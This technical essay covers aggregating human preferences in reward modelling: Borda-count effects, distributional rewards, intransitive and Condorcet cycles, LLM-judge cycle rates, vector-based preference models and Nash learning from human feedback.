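A majority prefers Thorough to each of the other responses, which makes it the **Condorcet winner**. But the reward model puts Brief first, because everyone prefers it to Warm. The model's scores imply that people choose Brief over Thorough 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known weaknesses of the Borda count.

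The result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If the developer had left out Warm, Thorough would have come first with 60% of the votes, even though nobody's opinion of Thorough or Brief would have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy also follows the Borda count, so DPO has the same problem.

Annotators can exploit the rule. If the 60% who want Thorough to win falsely claim to prefer Warm to Brief, Brief's average win rate falls to 40% and Warm's rises to 50%. Thorough's stays at 60%, so Thorough comes first.

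The Borda count does not measure how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for their studies. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to the 80% of users with high incomes, and mentioning it is worth 10 points to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons and gets the lower reward.

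No other training method could reliably recover the average value from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the same anonymous comparisons can come from populations with different average values. If the grant were worth only 1 point to low-income students, the average would favour leaving it out, but every label would stay the same. Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their average values if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response. The grant example does not meet this condition, because income affects the value of one response far more than the other.

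One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a small group with extreme preferences can't dominate the result, as it can in an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following such a group could be dangerous.

### Vote shares as training targets

A developer with several labels per pair can use the share of annotators who preferred each response as a soft label for training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses these shares to train a set of reward functions instead of one. The share of functions that score a response higher should match the share of annotators who preferred it, so if three quarters of annotators choose Thorough, three quarters of the functions should score it higher. Each function can guide a separate policy.

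MultiPref has only four labels per pair, so each pair's vote share is very noisy. If the true choice probability is 75%, the share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and if annotators are evenly split, all four still agree one time in eight. The study also excludes tie labels, so when two annotators pick Thorough and two see a tie, the recorded share for Thorough is 100%. Counting each tie as half a vote would give 75%.

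*RE-PO* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as error. It estimates how reliable each MultiPref annotator is while training the policy. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained with plain DPO when an AI judge compared them. But an annotator who consistently prefers short answers in a group that mostly prefers long ones will often disagree with the majority, and can get a low reliability score without making any mistakes.

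### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose **distributional preference learning**, in which a model predicts a range of possible values for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If an annotator prefers A, the loss is

loss = −log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

This model is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, except that the spread can come from differences between people or instructions as well as from one person's wavering. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values instead of assuming a bell curve.

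A model can learn something about a response's spread from data that records only which response won. A response that divides people wins less often against poor responses than one with the same mean that people agree about, as with Thurstone's ambiguous handwriting. A single pair isn't enough to estimate the spread, though, because the formula gives 50% whenever the means are equal, whatever the standard deviations.

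Compare a divided group of annotators with an indifferent one. In the divided group, opinions of the difference between Thorough and Brief have a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 3. In the indifferent group, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation 0.25. Suppose that people call a difference below 0.5 a tie and one above 1.5 a strong preference, the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues use:

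| | Divided group | Indifferent group |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Thorough in a forced choice | 51% | 50% |
| Bradley–Terry reward gap | 0.04 | 0 |
| Calls a tie, if allowed | 13% | 95% |
| Strongly prefers Thorough | 32% | 0% |
| Strongly prefers Brief | 30% | 0% |

A reward model trained on forced choices learns practically the same reward gap between Thorough and Brief for both groups. In both cases the policy keeps producing the two responses about as often as the reference model did. This suits the indifferent group, but many users in the divided group will get a response they strongly dislike. Telling the groups apart would take almost 20,000 forced choices, but only a few dozen answers if annotators could report ties and how strong their preferences are.

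Zhang and colleagues therefore train their model to predict the full distribution of answers, including ties and strong preferences. They also let the two responses' values be correlated during training and set a higher correlation when more annotators judged the pair a tie. After training, they flag a pair as divided if the predicted standard deviations are large relative to the difference in means.

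They measured success with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
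| Mean and variance, winners only | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, ties and strengths | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

For the Bradley–Terry models, a small reward gap served as the sign of division, and it worked slightly worse than guessing. The models that use ties, strengths or full ratings identify divided pairs better without losing much accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 is low, because a model comparing a divided pair with an undivided one would rank the wrong pair as more divisive 35% of the time. That might be enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to decide automatically that a pair is divided.

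The low accuracy of the version trained on winners alone may be due more to this experiment than to the method. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their mean-and-variance model correctly predicted which response people had judged more helpful in 68.4% of pairs, compared with 68.2% for a standard reward model.

HH-RLHF gave them a way to test whether the method detects a known hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other, and the reward model could not see which instruction applied. The researchers calculated

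r² = (variance of the predicted means) / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation in value. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data revealed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the model was given no label for it.

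The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The categorical model did so in 32.1% of cases when it compared average values. When the researchers instead scored each response by a value near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

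Scoring by the bottom of the range works here because the low values come from harmful content. But the model cannot distinguish harmfulness from other causes of a wide range, so the same rule would also penalize a joke that half of users love and the other half find tasteless. A policy trained on such scores would favour bland responses that nobody minds.

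## Where intransitive preferences come from

A reward model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. If annotators prefer Thorough to Brief, Brief to Warm, and Warm to Thorough, no set of scores can give the preferred response the higher score in every pair. An **intransitive cycle** like this can arise by chance, because people choose inconsistently between responses they like about equally. It can also come from one person who judges different pairs by different criteria, or from a group whose members each have a consistent ranking. Chance cycles average out as labels accumulate, so they are not a reason to abandon scores. The other two kinds can persist no matter how many labels a developer collects.

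### Cycles that arise by chance

An annotator who can't tell three responses apart and flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle 25% of the time. The three flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Six fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

Weak preferences barely lower this rate. In the table, Thorough beats Brief and Brief beats Warm at the rate in the first column. The rate at which Thorough beats Warm follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

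| Neighbouring responses | Thorough over Warm | Thorough > Brief > Warm > Thorough | Opposite circle | Any cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2% |

In statistics, a **circular triad** is a set of three options whose comparisons form a circle. Statisticians don't need to search for longer circles separately, because these contain circular triads. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a circular triad, and if C beats A, then A, B and C form one.

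Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a quick way to count circular triads when a judge has compared every pair among *n* options. In any triad that fits a ranking, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with *s* wins is therefore at the top of s(s − 1)/2 such triads, and the remaining triads must be circular:

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

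Suppose five responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are ten triads, of which 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 fit a ranking, so two are circular. The **coefficient of consistency**, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced, compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads) / (maximum)

The maximum number of circular triads among *n* responses is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if it is even. For five responses the maximum is 5, so two circular triads give a ζ of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

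As the number of options grows, the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards 25%, which is also the average share for coin flips. With many options, a coefficient near zero therefore suggests that the judge is guessing. With five options, coin flips give an average coefficient of 0.5, so coefficients from datasets with different numbers of responses per prompt aren't directly comparable.

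One wrong label can also produce several cycles. If an annotator compares every pair among eight responses and makes only one mistake, misclicking to choose the worst response over the best, each of the six responses in between forms a cycle with those two.

A judge's preferences can be unstable even if their answers contain few cycles. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge who drew a new random ranking each day and followed it would never produce a cycle within a day. They had three language models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

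### Testing the direction of a cycle

The two directions have equal probabilities in every row of the table because of how Bradley–Terry defines the odds. The ratio of one direction's probability to the other's is the product of the odds around the circle:

e^(r_T − r_B) × e^(r_B − r_W) × e^(r_W − r_T) = e^0 = 1

Here T, B and W stand for Thorough, Brief and Warm. Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the ratio is 1 whatever the scores are. If one direction of the cycle consistently appears more often than the other, the data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

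The direction of the cycles is much more informative than their total number. Suppose an annotator's preferences among three responses really are circular, and each response beats the next 60% of the time. A cycle then appears in 28% of rounds, only slightly more than the 25% expected from coin flips. But 21.6% of rounds produce a cycle in the preferred direction and only 6.4% in the opposite direction. In a hundred rounds, that is about 22 cycles against 6. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 270 times. The calculation assumes that rounds are independent. An annotator who remembers an accidental cycle and repeats it would also produce an imbalance.

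An imbalance between the two directions is evidence against Bradley–Terry but not necessarily against transitivity. Under Thurstone's Case V, one direction is more than twice as common as the other when each response beats the next-best one 90% of the time. The imbalance can be much larger when some responses are similar. In the earlier example with a revised draft, Thorough+ beat Thorough 95% of the time, Thorough and Brief were even, and Thorough+ beat Brief 57% of the time. The circle in which Thorough+ beats Thorough, Thorough beats Brief and Brief beats Thorough+ then appears in 20% of rounds, and the opposite circle in 1.4%. This imbalance arises even though the three responses have fixed values, with Thorough+ the highest.

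A developer therefore also has to check whether the majority preferences form a cycle. In the example with Thorough+ they do not, because Thorough+ wins most of its comparisons with both other responses. When each response beats the next 60% of the time, and the last beats the first at the same rate, the cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity.

### One person's shifting criteria

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when options differ in several aspects and a different aspect decides each comparison. This happened with the annotator in the earlier example, who valued advice on the deposit in one pair and tone in another.

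The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which Amos Tversky built gambles to produce such a circle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. Between neighbouring gambles, the difference in shading is hard to see and the difference in prize is obvious. Between *a* and *e*, the difference in shading is obvious too. Tversky expected some people to follow this rule:

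1. If the chances of winning differ by no more than a threshold, ignore them and take the larger prize.
2. If they differ by more, take the better chance.

Someone who follows the rule prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*, but *e* to *a*. Tversky called the rule a lexicographic semiorder. It uses two scales of value, and the size of the difference on one decides whether the other matters. Luce's semiorder has only one scale, so it cannot contain a cycle of preferences.

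Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of circular choices, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times over five sessions. Most of the eight tended to choose the larger prize when the two gambles were most similar and the better chance of winning when they were most different. None of them realized afterwards that their choices had been circular. Because of the screening, the experiment shows that such preferences are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

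An annotator could apply the same rule to text. Suppose three drafts are 200, 300 and 400 words long, and each longer draft covers one more topic. An annotator who ignores length differences of 100 words but favors the shorter draft when the difference is larger would prefer the 300-word draft to the 200-word one and the 400-word draft to the 300-word one, because each covers more. The same annotator would prefer the 200-word draft to the 400-word one because it is 200 words shorter.

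Later researchers questioned whether even Tversky's eight students had circular preferences. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of them.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised a more basic objection. A person might have a perfectly transitive ranking at every moment but a different one from moment to moment. Averaged over many answers, this person's choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity, just as a group's can. To allow for this, they tested a weaker condition, which in terms of the three responses is

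1 ≤ P(Thorough over Brief) + P(Brief over Warm) + P(Warm over Thorough) ≤ 2

Any ranking of responses A, B and C agrees with one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A. If an annotator's ranking changes between choices, the probabilities of these three preferences must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. An annotator who shows each preference 60% of the time has a sum of 1.8, which a changing ranking can explain. At 75%, the sum is 2.25, which is too high. In a new version of Tversky's experiment with 18 participants, nearly all the data were compatible with changing but transitive preferences.

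Michael Birnbaum replied that averages can hide circular choices. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the rest. Each choice probability is then 50% and the three sum to 1.5, which is within the limits, even though the annotator's preferences are circular every day. Birnbaum also objected that the test treats repeated answers as independent. Regenwetter and colleagues defended their test as more parsimonious.

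The dispute is partly about what the data have to show. The choice probabilities in most of these experiments are consistent with circular preferences but can also be explained without them. Birnbaum's point implies that developers collecting annotations should keep each annotator's three answers from one session together, because choice probabilities alone don't show which answers were given together.

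### Circles in a group of consistent people

The Condorcet paradox, in which individually consistent annotators produce a circular majority preference, can occur with only three people. For example, it occurs if Ana ranks Thorough over Brief over Warm, Ben ranks Brief over Warm over Thorough, and Carla ranks Warm over Thorough over Brief.

| | Thorough or Brief | Brief or Warm | Warm or Thorough |
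|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thorough | Brief | Thorough |
| Ben | Brief | Brief | Warm |
| Carla | Thorough | Warm | Warm |
| Majority | Thorough | Brief | Warm |

This is a **Condorcet cycle**, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. If a developer gives each pair to one of the three at random, the labels form the majority's circle 30% of the time (8 in 27) and the opposite circle 4% of the time (1 in 27). A test of direction would therefore reject Bradley–Terry, although all three annotators have transitive preferences. Showing one annotator all three pairs several times would reveal the source:

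| Source of the cycle | One annotator's repeated answers | Majority of many annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | occasional circles in both directions | usually no circle |
| Shifting criteria | mostly the same circle | a circle if annotators share the criteria |
| Aggregation | no circle, apart from mistakes | a circle |

Three annotators who each rank three options at random will produce a Condorcet cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations). In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated whole populations by drawing random proportions for the six possible rankings, and about 6% of these populations were cyclic.

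The same paper proves that some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, provided that no pair is tied. It then shows that cycles become almost certain as responses multiply. With *n* responses and at least three annotators,

P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses and draws it independently of the others. In one version, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly applying Luce's choice rule to the responses that remain. The responses' weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

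The probability rises so fast because each additional group of three responses is another chance for a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three. With three annotators and all rankings equally likely, each group independently has a 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is 44%. With 300 responses, it is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher, because cycles can also form among responses from different groups.

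The theorem supports a weaker claim than Liu, Long and colleagues' conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. When annotators draw rankings by Luce's rule, the probability that a random annotator prefers one response to another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population perfectly, and cycles appear only because so few annotators decide each majority. If the weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles among a given set of responses rarer. Suppose the population prefers Thorough to Brief 75% of the time and Brief to Warm 60% of the time. Three annotators then produce a Condorcet cycle in 1.9% of cases, with both directions equally likely, as with chance cycles. Ana, Ben and Carla's circle would persist in a large population only if that population were divided as they are.

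A cycle also doesn't have to include the most popular response. In one of the paper's examples, three responses beat one another in a cycle with 51% to 54% of the votes, while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%. A developer who only wants the most popular response could ignore that cycle.

### Mixtures of rankings in people and models

A single ranking can hide divisions within a real population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings to votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The main ranking accounts for 59% of the votes and favors children and pregnant women. Another accounts for 26% and favors doctors and executives over them, and a third accounts for the remaining 15%.

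The same analysis treats a language model's repeated answers as if they came from a group. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging which of two jokes is funnier. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. The excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity persisted when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order constant.

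Some of the rankings look more like confusion than competing values. When judging which of two US cities has more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is the 19th largest. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot separate a mixture of rankings from correlated noise, so a good fit does not prove that a model or a person switches between distinct points of view.

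### Cycle rates of AI judges

Most published cycle rates are for language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models on long answers to questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' responses to the same instructions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 on public preference data, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare every pair among 80 political texts.

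| Study | Judge | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | four models | 0.8–4.1% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
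| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |

The rates are not fully comparable, because the studies count differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* checks how often a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge that chose at random would fail this test 50% of the time, not 25%. Most of the judges are models from 2023 to 2025, and weaker judges tend to produce more cycles, so the higher figures may overstate the problem for current models.

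Cycles are more common among options of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was just below the coin-flip rate for every set of chatbots. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the responses apart and mostly followed biases, such as favouring a response because of its position. JEV's answers were also less consistent when they were less certain. Reversing the order of two statements changed the winner in 37% of pairs where the model gave its choice a probability below 50%, and in none where the probability was above 95%.

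These cycles mostly disappear in averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no circle among 20 chatbots.

Gupta and Kumar warn that low averages hide inconsistent judgments on individual documents' summaries, since 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it assessed. Much of this follows from the number of triples, because eight summaries form 56. At Llama 3.1's rate of 0.8% circular triples, cycles spread at random would appear in 36% of documents, and the actual share was 33%. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated, because at its rate of 4.1% a random spread would put a cycle in about 90% of documents, but only 50% had one. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were circular, which is within the normal range for choices made by coin flip.

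Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few of a judge's answers as possible. The resulting rankings did not consistently agree better with human rankings, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that the cycles are scattered noise.

### Evidence of cycles in human judgments

No published study appears to report how often one annotator's preferences among three chatbot responses form a cycle. The closest evidence comes from *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2021), in which online workers judged which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. The study covered 12 queries with 12 pages each and collected at least three judgments for every pair. The table shows the share of sets of three pages for which the combined judgments were transitive.

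| Answers available | Triples | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | all | 96% |
| With a tie option | all | 75% |
| With a tie option | no ties | 98% |
| With a tie option | one tie | 90% |
| With a tie option | two or three ties | 32% |

About four fifths of the transitivity failures involved two ties and a winner, the pattern that a just-noticeable difference produces. Only about 2% of the triples without ties were circles of three clear preferences. The drop from 96% to 75% therefore does not mean that a tie button makes preferences circular.

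The 4% of circular triples under forced choice could also arise without anyone having circular preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, three pages would form a circle about 4% of the time if the best beat the second-best, and the second-best beat the worst, in 85% of comparisons. The pages came in equal numbers from three levels of relevance, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Pairs of chatbot responses are often closer in quality. Different workers also judged different pairs, so these cycles could come from combining their judgments as well as from chance. For single judges, Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study of six trained people whose judgments were transitive in 99% of triples.

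*Carrot and Stick* (2024) looked for Condorcet cycles in people's rankings of types of sushi and found none in the subset of the data it selected. However, strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model requires, held in only 69% of the triples. Tastes in this group therefore differed enough to violate the model's assumptions without producing a cycle.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for circular patterns in 15,001 votes comparing 32 chatbots on Arena. Since noise alone produces some circularity, the researchers compared the votes with simulated ones from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The estimated excess circularity was largest for coding prompts. However, the result for each pair of chatbots combines votes from different visitors on different prompts. Chatbot A could beat B on poetry, B could beat C on code and C could beat A on history, even if every visitor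 ranked the responses to each prompt consistently.

Some work on training methods for circular preferences uses constructed cycles instead of cycles that people produced. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds its test data from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers picked three responses that form a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, then labelled each pair by the quality that gave the desired winner. This tests whether a model can learn a cycle that no annotator expressed.

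*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) refers to "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice", but its main language experiments use scores from reward models, which cannot produce cycles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork also describe human preferences as often intransitive, citing another paper. Their process corrects or gives less weight to labels that form a cycle and contradict a reward model trained on human-checked data. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it would also erase real ones, because a reward model always contradicts at least one of the three labels in a cycle.

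Evidence about intransitivity is scarce largely because of how developers collect preferences. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Even when there are more, sampling pairs at random leaves few triples of responses with all three comparisons. If annotators judge half of all pairs, only one triple in eight has all three, and fewer still have all three from the same person.

A developer could test this directly by writing drafts of 200, 300 and 400 words for each of 200 prompts and having one annotator judge all three pairs for each prompt. If about 22% of the triples formed a circle, there would be 44 cycles, and Bradley–Terry predicts about 22 in each direction. By chance, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 13 in favour of the direction Tversky's rule predicts would occur only about 1% of the time, counting equally uneven splits the other way. But neighbouring drafts are also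 more alike and so easier to compare, which can tilt the split without any circular preference. To show a circular preference, the annotator would also have to prefer the longer draft in most neighbouring pairs and the 200-word draft in most comparisons with the 400-word one.

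## Training on intransitive preferences

Suppose annotators pick Thorough over Brief, Brief over Warm, and Warm over Thorough, each 90% of the time, and a dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score because each wins 50% of its comparisons overall, 90% against one opponent and 10% against the other. Annotators who flipped a coin for every pair would produce the same scores. In both cases, training a policy on these scores would leave the odds among the three responses unchanged.

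Equal scores give an average loss of 0.69 per comparison, above the ideal value of 0.33 that a model would reach by predicting 90% for each pair. If the preferences were coin flips, 0.69 would be the best any model could do.

The scores are also equal only when the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair. If it contains twice as many comparisons of Thorough with Brief as of each other pair, Thorough scores 0.66 higher than Brief, with Warm halfway between. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the policy's odds of writing Thorough rather than Brief by about 700, only because the developer sampled that pair more often.

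Most cycles would be less regular. Take a group of annotators with these rankings:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Thorough | Brief | Warm |
| 40% | Warm | Thorough | Brief |
| 20% | Brief | Warm | Thorough |

Thorough beats Brief 80% of the time, Brief beats Warm 60% of the time, and Warm beats Thorough 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0.27 for Thorough, 0 for Warm and −0.27 for Brief. These scores contradict two of the three majorities, because they put Thorough above Warm and Warm above Brief.

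### Vectors in place of scores

A network that reads both responses together can represent a cycle, since it can give each pair its own probability. But comparing 64 responses this way takes 2,016 readings, and the answer can change with the order of the two texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that reads each response once and gives it a vector, or list of numbers. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

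score(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A over B) = σ(score)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called **skew-symmetry**. The two choice probabilities therefore add up to 1, and a response compared with itself has a 50% chance of being chosen.

The formula has a geometric meaning. The score equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle:

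| Response | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0° | (1.59, 0) |
| Brief | 120° | (−0.80, 1.38) |
| Warm | 240° | (−0.80, −1.38) |

For Thorough over Brief, the score is 1.59 × 1.38 − 0 × (−0.80), or about 2.2, which gives a probability of 90%. The other two steps of the cycle give the same result.

If the second number in every vector is 1, the score becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With more dimensions, the model sums the scores from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any table of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In the version they trained, every vector has length 1, and a separate output computed from the prompt sets each plane's weight.

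They tested the model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback's ratings. It predicted every test comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the limit of 67% for a test made up of whole cycles, though they compare the Bradley–Terry model's results to random guessing.

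On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised the average score of a 2-billion-parameter reward model from 74.9 to 82.3. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with the same base model and similar data, and most of the gain disappeared. Bradley–Terry scored 79.8, and the General Preference Model scored 81.0 at best.

### Adding a scalar reward to the cycle

Some responses may form a cycle while another beats them all. Suppose a fourth response is better than Thorough, Brief and Warm. In two dimensions, the three would all have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise of it, but a cycle has to go all the way round. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore proposes a Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary reward:

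score(A over B) = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is the General Preference Model's score. It can't exceed 2.54 in the example above, so the fourth response would beat each of the others at least 81% of the time if its reward were 4 points higher than theirs.

The paper also argues that extra dimensions cannot reliably solve this problem without a separate reward. Its proof shows that no vector for the fourth response beats all the responses in the cycle, but only for one fixed choice of their vectors. The paper's own construction shows that four dimensions are enough if all the vectors can be chosen freely, with one plane for the cycle and the other for the dominant response.

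The split into two parts comes from a theorem about games. Take each response's average log-odds against all the responses, itself included, as its reward. The difference in rewards is the transitive part of a comparison, and whatever remains is cyclic. For the group with three rankings:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough over Brief | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
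| Brief over Warm | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Warm over Thorough | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The transitive part ranks Thorough first, as Bradley–Terry does. The cyclic part is equally strong at every step and reverses two of the three results.

### Learned cycles or a more flexible model

The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, with the best variant of each kind of model in each row.

| | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
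|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, average | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| 8 billion parameters, average | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, Ties | 37.25 | 38.24 | 39.22 |
| 8 billion parameters, Ties | 73.53 | 73.53 | 74.51 |

With 2 billion parameters, the hybrid model scores 1.23 points higher than the General Preference Model and 1.70 higher than Bradley–Terry. Learned cycles are unlikely to explain this gain. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model scores correct or better responses above worse ones, which a scalar reward can represent perfectly, and it has no questions on which people's preferences form a cycle.

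The gains are also small for a test of this size. Scores in the Ties category move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 questions, so the hybrid model leads there by one question. By a rough calculation, the choice of questions alone gives each average for the smaller model a standard error of about 1.3 points, although testing all the models on the same questions reduces the error in the differences between their averages. Removing one design detail at a time, such as the output that weights the cyclic term by prompt, changed the hybrid model's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points.

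The trained model also doesn't separate the transitive and cyclic parts cleanly. The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the smaller model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so responses whose vectors point in some directions tend to beat the rest, and the term partly acts as a second reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the term may carry transitive signal.

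The best evidence that these models can learn cycles comes from constructed data, including sets in which a fourth response beats three others that form a cycle. Both models learned to recognize the dominant response first and then the cycle, and the hybrid model learned the dominant response faster. To find out whether the models learn people's cycles, researchers would need repeated judgments of all three pairs from the same annotators. Researchers could train on some of the repeats and check whether the cyclic term improves predictions of the rest. They should also train the model on labels simulated from a single ranking, to see how much cyclicity it finds when the underlying preferences are transitive.

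### Nash learning

A preference model without a single reward leaves open which responses the policy should write. In **Nash learning from human feedback**, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, two policies compete. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that one beats the other. The developer looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

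maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a win rate above 50%. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

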